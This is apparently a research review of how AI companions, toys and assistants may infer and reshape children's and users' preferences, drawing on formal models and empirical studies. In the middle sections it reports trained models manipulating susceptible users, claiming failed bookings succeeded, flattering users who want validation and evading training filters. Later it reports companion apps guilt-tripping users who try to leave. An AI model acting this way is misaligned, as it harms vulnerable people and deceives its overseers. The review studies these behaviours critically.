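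Audio models are better at recognising the sounds children make than at inferring what the children want. In *ChildVox*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained six models to tell whether babies were crying from hunger, loneliness or discomfort. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.30 to 0.33, about what guessing would achieve if the three causes were equally common. The same models scored 0.62 to 0.72 at sorting children's sounds into categories such as crying, laughing and speech-like syllables.

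### Children as teachers

An older child can give a system deliberate feedback, which leaves it less to guess. Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025), in *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, had children aged eight and nine teach French to a small robot at a British primary school. The robot chose one of three answers, and the child pressed a button to mark it right or wrong. The robot then updated the value it gave that answer:

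new value = old value + α × (feedback − old value)

The child's feedback is +1 for right and −1 for wrong, and α sets how much each piece of feedback changes an answer's value. If α is 0.5, marking an answer right twice raises its value from 0 to 0.75. One mistaken "wrong" then lowers it to about −0.13, so the robot depends heavily on the child's accuracy. In data from 53 children, the feedback was correct 89% of the time for vocabulary and 74% for grammar. Children who taught the robot also remembered the vocabulary better two weeks later than those who practised alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly on grammar.

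The study by Tarakli and colleagues shows that eight-year-olds can train a robot on facts. The children's teachers had covered the material two days earlier, and the children could press a button to look up the answer. The researchers could also check each response against the correct French. If the children had been teaching the robot what they liked, there would have been no correct answers to look up or check against.

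People's feedback can be unreliable because they react late or get stuck. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment at an Amsterdam science museum, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a video-game character by pressing buttons for reward and punishment. To allow for the delay in people's reactions, the system spread the credit for each press over the character's preceding actions. The researchers excluded 63 visitors, including some who got stuck and alternated quickly between the two buttons. A home assistant would have to detect such unreliable feedback by itself.

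The same work describes two earlier robots that learned from how children seemed to feel. One was a tutor that 34 preschool children used over two months. Its reward combined how pleased and how engaged a child's face looked, and it used this reward to adapt how it motivated each child. The other played chess with 40 children and learned which kinds of empathy to show by observing how a child's apparent mood changed afterwards.

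These two robots come closest to learning from a child's own reactions, but they learned which of their actions got a good response. None of these studies inferred what a real child wanted and then tested the answer in a new situation, so there is very little evidence that the theorems and simulations apply to real children. A robot rewarded for a child's expression is also rewarded for producing that expression when the child isn't getting what she wants.

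## Systems that change the preferences they learn

A robot that is rewarded when a girl smiles can find out what she wants and provide it. It can also get her to want something that is easier to provide. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) leaves out the second possibility because it treats people's wants as fixed while the observer studies them. But once a system acts on what it has learned, its actions help form the wants it observes next.

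Suppose the home assistant notices that the girl keeps asking for a third story, and offers to tell it. She enjoys it and asks again the next night. After a month she expects three stories and would rather hear them from the assistant than from her father. The assistant infers that she prefers its stories, so it offers more of them, and the preference grows. Better inference wouldn't break this loop, since the assistant is right about what she wants at every stage. The loop can arise without anyone planning it, because training that rewards total satisfaction favours any behaviour that raises the total, including changing the person.

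### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this loop, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. To the usual description of the situation, s, it adds the person's state of mind, θ. This covers anything that affects how the person judges things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward for an action depends on θ, and the action can change θ:

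reward = r_θ(s, a)

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′)

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which lets him return to his usual self. His two states of mind score these actions very differently:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual self | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, taking each score from his state of mind at the time. If he starts as his usual self, the totals are:

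| Number of steps | Always push | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Compared with doing nothing, the first push loses 110 points and each later push gains 90. Over one or two steps, the system scores highest by leaving Bob alone. Over any longer period, it scores highest by pushing every time, although at the start Bob would have wanted it never to push, even if he later became a believer.

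Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two states of mind, where the person can't return to the first after entering the second. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than any average they could reach without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. This holds even if causing the change lowers the score at first, because the later gains outweigh the loss over a long enough period. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

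One possible defence of the sum is that converting Bob does him good if Bob the believer really gains so much. This defence assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method of learning rewards can guarantee that. If Bob's usual self knew how the system would use his scores, he could protect himself by reporting −10,000 instead of −100. The believer could then raise his own scores in reply, and so on without end. The sum therefore needs a justification, though this doesn't show that it is wrong.

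### Whose judgement should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, four of which cover the main options. Two more of their examples help show how these four differ. In the first, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but is glad of them once she has energy. In the second, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate a poet's life.

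| What the system maximises | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | Pushes conspiracy theories | Nudges her to exercise | Leaves him alone |
| The person's wants at the start | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| The person's wants at the end | Pushes conspiracy theories | Nudges her to exercise | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
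| Benefits that every possible self would accept | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |

Judging a system by what people want at the end gives it the most freedom to influence them. Even a single push now scores well, because Bob is already a believer when he does the scoring and gives it 100. This objective is meant to capture people's better judgment in hindsight, but it ignores the system's power to change their preferences before they look back. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual training of chat assistants, in which raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can score well by persuading the rater, for example by using flattery or leaving something out.

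Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he started as a sceptic. If the system had first learned his preferences when he already believed conspiracy theories, it would keep showing them to him, and if he then began to doubt them, it would push him back towards believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months wouldn't necessarily help, since he would ask for more conspiracy theories if he still believed them.

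This objective doesn't even prevent a system from changing people. The system turns Derek into a poet to satisfy his original ambition, and as a poet he rates his life −10 at every step. The objective doesn't count this new judgement, so the system carries on.

Under the cautious objective in the last row of the table, a policy is acceptable only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. From the acceptable policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one of these possible selves without making it worse for another. When the selves disagree strongly, as Bob's do, inaction is the only acceptable policy. Carroll and colleagues see this as the objective's main weakness, since some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to influence people.

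Another possible remedy is to plan less far ahead. A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob's usual self unchanged. However, it would also serve clickbait, because clickbait gets immediate clicks and only a system that plans further ahead can account for the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

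Bob's case and Diana's are mathematically identical, with the same scores and the same effects for each action. This may be the most important result. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these numbers can give both answers. This problem goes beyond Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring what people want, because here the system already knows every reward function a person could have, and someone still has to decide which changes are good.

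### A child whose wants have to change

We can at least imagine leaving Bob as he was, but a four-year-old will change no matter what anyone does. Much of her upbringing is meant to change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* points out that education deliberately shapes preferences for things like fairness and self-control. It also cites research in which choosing something made people value it more, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Many of a four-year-old's preferences are weak or uncertain, so she may be especially prone to this effect.

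Suppose the home assistant helps to plan the girl's meals and evenings. Each of the four objectives leads to trouble:

- **Her wants at each moment.** The assistant gains by getting her used to whatever it can supply most easily, such as sweet snacks and its own stories. Once she wants them, every serving scores well.
- **Her wants at the start.** The assistant goes on serving a seven-year-old according to what she liked at four. It never offers peas again, and it treats a new interest in football as a departure from her real wants.
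- **Her wants at the end.** Someone has to say when the end is. At five she may approve of whatever she has got used to, and if it is adulthood, the assistant will have helped to form the adult who judges it.
- **Benefits every possible self would accept.** The girl could grow up to love the violin or to resent every lesson. If each of these possible selves has a veto, the assistant can't encourage her to practise, or do much else that matters.

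Under the cautious objective, the assistant therefore does nothing, but doing nothing also influences a child. In the model, inaction means letting a person's preferences develop as they would have without the system. An adult who installs an app can compare life with it to life before it, but a girl who has had the assistant since birth has no such comparison, and her parents have arranged their evenings around it. If it stops telling her stories, she may watch cartoons instead. If she asks why her grandmother is in hospital and it doesn't answer, she may conclude that people don't talk about such things.

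Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define, and advise more caution about influence in those cases. That advice is sensible for a company deciding whether to sell such an assistant, but less useful to an assistant already in the house, which has to respond to the girl somehow.

Influence on a young child isn't always harmful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use AI assistants, that children appropriately defer to their parents. They consider deference a problem when it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit that person's own values. This test is harder to apply to a four-year-old's values than to her beliefs, because many of her values have yet to form.

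### What models learn from users' approval

Bob is an invention, but researchers have trained language models on users' approval and observed what they learned. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small chat model that had already had safety training. They let it talk to simulated users, which other language models played, and recorded which conversations the users liked or disliked. They then trained the model to produce more of what users liked, and repeated the process several times. The experiment covered four kinds of conversation:

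| Conversation | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Say that it had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Having tried it, because it felt good at first | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
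| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

In the table, every user rewards bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users rewarding it. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage the harmful wishes of the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. It could still pick out the susceptible users when the notes didn't call them gullible.

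The researchers tried two fixes, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

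The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because those users were undecided and the model pushed them towards acting. But Williams and colleagues measured simulated users' actions and ratings, and didn't test whether anyone's preferences changed permanently. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over longer ones was unstable. The study is good evidence that training a model on user approval can lead it to exploit susceptible users if they exist, but it can't show how many real people would respond like the simulated ones.

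*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later examined what happens when a model can't tell which users are susceptible. It used RLVER, a training environment for empathetic chatbots that rewards a model for improving the mood of simulated users. About a quarter of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The study varied this share between 0% and 50%, then tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Half of the posters were at fault.

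Before training, the model told 34% of the posters who were at fault that they were not to blame. This rate was 34–36% after training without any users who wanted validation, and it rose by 3 to 4 points for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users. Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters, as the rate rose by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no request.

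The model still identified who was at fault about as accurately as before, but it sided with all posters more often. When the researchers instead told the model during training what each poster wanted, it cleared those seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault.

Together, the two studies suggest that the information a model has about its users determines which of them it harms. A home assistant with detailed information about a family could learn to flatter only the member who responds to flattery, while a toy that can't tell one child from another might flatter them all. Standard tests for flattery largely missed the change in both studies. Zhang and colleagues also relied on simulated users and trained mainly one small model. But five of six usable empathetic models released by other developers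 also cleared at-fault posters who asked for honesty more often than their base models did. Those models differed from their base models in other ways too, so the cause is less certain.

Competition can have similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

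Evidence from real users is less direct. *Position* (2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

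In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, which they often regretted. The above-average ratings fit the problem with Bob, since people whose beliefs have changed may approve of what changed them. But only some users give ratings, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a different answer.

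A company can weaken this incentive by training on more than raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite problematic replies, then had the model pick the best answer to each prompt. The answers it picked supported the user's loss of independence about as often as answers picked at random, so the model neither strongly encouraged the problem nor corrected it.

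### Alignment within a relationship

Most of these tests judge one reply or one short conversation. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that this is too narrow once people feel they have a relationship with a system. They propose judging a system by how it affects the user's feelings, wants and behaviour over time, given that user and system influence each other.

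People may see an AI as a partner in a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, when another system couldn't simply replace it, and when past conversations shape later ones. Kirk and colleagues expect personalisation and the ability to carry out tasks to strengthen all three. Their argument depends on the user perceiving a relationship, whether or not the AI feels anything. An attached user may want to please the system or feel indebted to it, and people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. The same advice could therefore change a person's wants more after a year of daily conversation than on the first day.

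"Social reward hacking" is when a system uses social cues to get short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Examples include flattery and attempts by Replika's companion chatbots to talk users out of deleting the app.

Kirk and colleagues organise their proposal around three psychological needs, each of which raises a dilemma:

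- **Competence.** Should the system satisfy what the user wants now, or challenge the user for the sake of long-term growth?
- **Autonomy.** How can people make choices that are their own when the system helps to shape what they want?
- **Relatedness.** How should the comfort of an AI companion weigh against the need for human relationships?

A girl's bedtime assistant has three choices to make. It could finish her sentences or wait while she struggles for a word, suggest the next game or let her get bored and invent one, and tell a third story or call her father.

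Developers who follow the proposal would look at the right period of time, but they would still need a way to decide which changes are acceptable. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to separate legitimate changes in preferences from undue influence. They suggest helping users to recognise patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. That could help someone who is uneasy about using a companion every night, but not Bob the believer, who endorses what the system did to him, or a four-year-old, who can't yet reflect in this way.

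A system that pursued long-term well-being could also become paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it is meant to help. Kirk and colleagues partly address this risk by saying that a system could use sound argument to help people change their habits if they want that help. But a system that waits to be asked may not help users who no longer want to change.

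Long-term effects are also hard to measure. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that ratings and usage reflect the immediate benefits of companionship, while current training methods pick up much less of its effect on a person's later relationships. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, for privacy reasons. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists as an open question whether anyone can build informative measures of alignment in this sense.

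Experiments can avoid part of this difficulty. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials that varied in small steps how strongly an AI sought a relationship and tracked people's "liking" and "wanting" over time. Measuring both could show whether people keep returning to a companion they enjoy less and less, a pattern that would look like success if only usage were measured. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for well-being.

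Studying only the user and the system can also miss effects on other people. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that a user's family and friends are harmed when an AI becomes the main partner for emotional conversations. It adds that someone who gets used to a companion without friction may come to want less friction from people too. Kirk and colleagues include human relationships among their dilemmas, but treat them as something for the user to balance. In a household, evaluators would also have to ask the father, who may miss reading to his daughter even if she is happy with the assistant's stories.

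## What is known about companion systems and children's development

It could take years to find out whether a companion changes what a child wants, but most experiments with children last a single session. Researchers know more about how many children use AI, whom children choose to ask, and how the systems reply.

The products also differ. *Talking to machines* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, defines AI companions as products marketed mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, are mainly for tasks, information and learning. The report adds that the two are becoming harder to tell apart, since both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation. Toys are a third kind, because they reach children who can't yet read or type.

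### How many children use them

Most older children in the UK now use general chatbots. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, announced its latest figures in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of children had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, and that 35% of the children who used them did so daily. Telecompaper applies the 81% to ages 11 to 17, but Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) applies it to ages 8 to 17.

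Far fewer children use companion apps than AI assistants. The eSafety Commissioner asked about the two separately in a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Children's use of AI toys is harder to measure. *AI and Parenting*, a survey of parents by the American children's hospital Lurie Children's, groups toys with other AI tools.

| Kind of system | Children | Share who use it or have used it |
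|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot | UK, up to age 17 | 81% |
| Any chatbot | Ireland, aged 8–12 | 55% |
| Any chatbot | Ireland, aged 12–15 | 76% |
| AI assistant | Australia, aged 10–17 | 78% |
| AI companion | Australia, aged 10–17 | 8% |
| AI tools, toys or chatbots | Children of the parents in the Lurie survey | 34% |

The type of app is a poor guide to how a child uses it. *Who's Raising Our Children* (Leaver, 2026) reports that 54% of the Australian children had used AI for personal or social reasons, such as asking what to do in a difficult situation. Most of those who discussed personal problems had first used AI for something else, often homework or entertainment. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that most British teenagers have used an AI companion, but it counts ChatGPT as one when a teenager treats it as a confidant. The share of teenagers with a "companion" can therefore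 be under a tenth or over half, depending on the definition.

The UK regulator Ofcom says that both children and adults are turning to chatbots for companionship. About 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot for company or for someone to talk to, while more than half had used one for homework or hobbies. Ofcom published these figures alongside *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on how people in the UK engage with AI companions and what this could mean for online safety.

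Children with fewer people to turn to seem to use chatbots more. In a survey reported by The Decoder, 71% of vulnerable children used chatbots, compared with 62% of their peers. The vulnerable children were also nearly three times as likely to use companion apps, and nearly a quarter of them said they used chatbots because they had no one else to talk to. Any later comparison of children who use companion apps with children who don't would therefore involve groups that already differed.

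### Whom children ask, and whom they believe

A companion can influence a child more easily if the child treats it as an authority. In September 2026, Astor, Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University published a related experiment, which SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes in detail. They had 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds choose whether to ask their own parent, who waited by a phone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT, which spoke through a tablet. Only the source the child chose would answer.

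Each child got seven questions of each of three types. Some were about facts, such as how far away the moon is. Some were about the child's own life, such as their first word. The rest were about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything. The researchers scored each type from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always the AI). The table converts the average scores into the share of questions for which children chose the AI:

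| Questions about | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 66% | 65% |
| Other people | 70% | 70% |
| The child's own life | 31% | 20% |

The researchers expected children to prefer the AI for facts and their parents for personal questions, but made no prediction about questions concerning other people. These questions often have no single right answer, and a parent may know the classmate a child is asking about, while ChatGPT does not. The children still chose the AI for these questions about as often as for facts, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

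When asked who knows most, 51% of the children named the AI and 23% their parents, but 82% said that the AI could make mistakes. Among the 35 eight-year-olds, 94% said it could, although only one thought their parent knew more than the AI. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

Novelty could explain part of the result. The children had just spent five minutes chatting with the AI, which knew their name and interests, and had seen a demonstration of what it could do. Some may have chosen it because they wanted to play with the tablet, but the researchers didn't ask them for their reasons. All the families came from one Swedish university city. The experiment measured whom children asked but didn't test whether they believed the answers or treated anyone differently afterwards.

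*How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* describes a study of about 30 children aged five and six who were learning about obscure animals. The children asked an Amazon Echo more questions than they asked a person, but were not significantly more likely to accept its answers. By age seven, children say they would choose a smart device over their parents, teachers or friends as a source of facts, according to Girouard and Gelman in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026).

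Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether younger children trust robots more than humans. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that three- to six-year-olds tended to side with the robot when a robot and a human gave conflicting information, though the children saw both only in online videos. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* describes a study in Singapore in which younger children accepted new information more readily from a human than from a robot, even when both had been wrong before. The two studies used different robots and tasks, so they don't support a general rule about whether preschoolers trust robots or humans more.

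There is stronger evidence that robots can sway children who could see the right answer for themselves. In *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), children aged seven to nine judged which of several lines matched another in length. Alone, they were right 87% of the time. When three small robots first gave the same wrong answer aloud, the children's accuracy fell to 75%, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. The robots did not sway adults doing the same task.

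This experiment shows that robots can exert social pressure on children, at least for a few minutes and when several robots agree. It doesn't show that the children believed the robots, because people in such experiments often go along with a group they think is wrong. It is still unknown whether a single chatbot at home has the same effect on a child's opinions, let alone on what the child wants.

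### AI toys and children under six

A four-year-old is more likely to encounter a companion system as a toy than as an app. In March 2026, Goodacre and Gibson at the University of Cambridge published the first systematic study of toys that hold open-ended conversations. *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (2026) says that the year-long project focused on children up to age five. According to Galaxus' *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, the researchers observed 14 children aged three to five from London family centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy with a chatbot inside.

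The children liked Gabbo at once and tried to include it in their games, but it was often a poor playmate. According to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), such toys can do badly at social and pretend play, misunderstand children and react inappropriately to their emotions. The researchers also thought the toys could support language and communication.

With only 14 children and one toy, the study can show that these failures happen, but not how common they are or whether they do lasting harm. A girl whose toy doesn't understand that her rabbit is being naughty may give up on pretending, explain the game more clearly, or go and find her father. These responses would affect her development in different ways, and researchers would have to follow children for much longer to tell the effects apart. The language benefit is just as uncertain, because observing children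 talking to a toy can't show that they learn more words than they would have without it.

One family's experience illustrates a more specific worry, that young children may do what an AI toy tells them to, whatever they think it is. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes two children, aged five and six, who named their AI toy Gremmy, tied a bow around its ear and put it to bed with their other toys. When its battery ran down, it told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he began to search the house.

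### Thirty days with a simulated child

It would be unethical to expose a child to a month of possibly harmful conversations to study the effects, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated the month in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*. Language models played the users, so no real child took part, and another language model judged how safely the companion had replied.

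Each simulated user has a set of psychological variables between 0 and 1, such as separation anxiety. At the start of each day, a program turns these variables into an inner monologue, which a language model uses to speak as the user. The user and the companion exchange up to seven turns, with reminders of relevant earlier conversations. At the end of the day, each variable can change by up to 0.2, depending on how the conversation went, and the system chooses what happens next in the user's life.

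The researchers tested six models as companions to simulated users in four age groups. They defined six risks for each group, and for each risk they created users of low, moderate and high vulnerability. This gave 6 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 432 relationships of 30 days each, or 12,960 simulated days.

The judge scored each day from 0 to 4, with higher scores for safer replies. For example, when a young child offers a toy a hamburger and asks whether it is hungry, the toy gets 0 if it claims that it will starve unless the child charges it, 1 if it says it was starving and the hamburger was delicious, 3 if it thanks the child and explains that it runs on electricity, and 4 if it also helps the child understand how living things differ from machines. When a day scored 0 or 1, the judge also looked for earlier replies that had led to the problem and took a point off the days they came from. On 100 sample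 episodes, its scores agreed substantially with the consensus of three human experts (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

Shen and colleagues created an index to measure how much a short test would miss. For each day, they calculated the percentage of relationships whose average score up to that day was at least as high as their first-day score, then averaged these percentages over the 30 days. A lower index means more relationships turned out less safe than they first looked.

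| Age of simulated user | Average safety score (0–4) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 2.91 | 55.3 |
| 7–13 | 3.17 | 54.5 |
| 14–18 | 3.17 | 51.3 |
| 19–29 | 2.64 | 56.1 |

The researchers conclude from this that short tests overstate safety, most of all for adolescents. They suggest that problems build up as a teenager confides more, tests limits and comes to rely on the companion. They estimate that test results settle after about 20 days, or 140 turns.

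The index is weak evidence for this conclusion, because it would be low even if the companions never got worse. For example, a companion might score 3 or 4 each day, with equal probability, for the whole month. Half of its relationships start with a 4, and their average falls below 4 after the first day that scores 3. The other half start with a 3, and their average can't fall below that. The percentage therefore drops from 100 to about 50, and the index is about 53, which is within the range in the table.

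The same effect could explain why adolescents had the worst result. Relationships that start near the top of the scale have more room to fall, and adolescents' average score was among the highest. Young adults had the lowest average score and the highest index. Comparing the average score on the first day with the average in the last week would be a better test of whether the companions deteriorated.

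The safety scores don't have this problem. With users aged three to six, the models did worst at discouraging the child from treating them as an authority (2.24) and at clearing up confusion about whether they were alive (2.41). They did better at following explicit rules, such as supporting parents and preventing harm to others. With teenagers who tested the boundaries of intimacy, all six models replied less safely to moderately vulnerable users than to highly vulnerable or resilient ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that open distress triggers a model's safeguards but a gradual approach does not.

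These scores describe how models reply to a child simulated by a language model. GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, also simulated the users in the youngest and oldest groups. A real four-year-old might lose interest after three days, misunderstand half of what the toy says, or ask her mother whether it is true. The simulation is useful for finding bad replies before a child hears them, but the designers wrote the resulting harm into the psychological variables.

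### Attachment, and companions that resist a goodbye

Half of the vulnerable children in a survey reported by The Decoder said that talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend. Such attachment isn't necessarily harmful, as children also get attached to blankets and imaginary friends. The worry is that a commercial companion can respond to the attachment, and that its maker may profit from it.

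The way a chatbot talks affects how close adolescents feel to it. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two versions of a chatbot conversation about the same everyday problem. In one version the chatbot spoke warmly, like a friend, and in the other it made clear that it was a machine and kept to information. The adolescents more often preferred the friendly version and found it more trustworthy, although they rated the two as about equally helpful. Parents were more likely than adolescents to prefer the version that made clear it was a machine. The adolescents who preferred the friendly version tended to have poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety.

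The result suggests that the children most drawn to the friendlier style have the least support elsewhere. It doesn't show that they become dependent on it, because preferring a friendly tone isn't dependence, and reading a conversation is very different from having one every night. A company that chose the style by asking young users what they liked would still pick the friendlier chatbot, even though they didn't find it more helpful.

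Some companion apps also put pressure on users who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In more than a third, the companion answered with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as when the chatbot let them go. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves.

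This is good evidence that the tactics exist and that they work on adults in the short term. The experiments didn't test children, but children probably find it at least as hard to leave, since a five-year-old may feel that a toy will be sad without them. A system that inferred what users want from the extra messages would also get it wrong.

Evidence on dependence over several weeks comes mainly from adults. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, whichever version they had. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so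 the results also can't show how people would have fared without one.

### Do companions replace people?

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia warns that dependence on an AI companion can reduce face-to-face contact, but notes that some studies suggest AI companionship might help with loneliness. Both effects could occur in the same teenager, who might use a companion sometimes when they would otherwise be lonely and sometimes when they would otherwise be with a friend.

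*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, of whom only 2.7% had used a chatbot for mental health support. Nearly all of those who had also got help from friends, family or professionals, and about two thirds still wanted more help. Most of them seem to have used the chatbot in addition to other help, but the survey can't show whether some would have talked to a friend sooner, or more openly, without it.

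In a Canadian survey of nearly 40,000 students in grades 4 to 12, more than a fifth had asked an AI for emotional support or advice, Horváth (2026) reports in *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben*. This is a much higher share than in England, probably in large part because the surveys asked different questions. A child can ask for advice about a quarrel without thinking of it as mental health support. The Canadian children who had asked an AI were twice as likely to have clinical-level emotional difficulties as those who hadn't. The gap shrank when the researchers allowed for loneliness and other background factors, but it didn't disappear.

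The Canadian researchers think it is more likely that struggling children turn to chatbots than that chatbots cause their struggles. That fits the evidence on vulnerable children, although each could contribute to the other. In an American survey that Horváth also describes, about a fifth of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and nearly two thirds of those had told nobody. Parents have good reason to worry about this secrecy, but some of these young people may have had nobody they were willing to tell, and without a chatbot they might not have asked anyone for advice.

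Experiments with adults provide some evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the effect recurred each day over a week. A week is too short to show whether participants would come to see less of their friends. Companions could plausibly relieve children's loneliness and also reduce their human contact, but there is no trial evidence for either effect.

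The home assistant might therefore have opposite effects in two households. If it tells a girl a story while her father is at work, it may give her company she would not otherwise have had, but if it tells the story when he is home and ready to read to her, it replaces him. A survey that asks only how often children use the assistant would not distinguish these cases.

### Agreement and persuasion

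Training on users' approval can teach a model to flatter them, and a child who always hears agreement may get less practice at being wrong, waiting or making up after a quarrel. Researchers have shown that some models agree too readily, but not that this makes children worse at getting on with other children.

Tests of how AI systems reply to prejudice suggest that companions are riskier than general assistants. Children of the Digital Age describes a 2026 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that works on extremism. The institute held 180 test conversations with ten AI systems about hatred of Jews, women and migrants. About one in 30 replies from mainstream systems was high-risk, and among those systems companions did worse than general assistants. Harmful replies, which mostly supported conspiracy theories, became more likely as conversations went on. This last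 result gives some independent support to Shen and colleagues' conclusion, although the conversations had at most ten prompts and no children took part.

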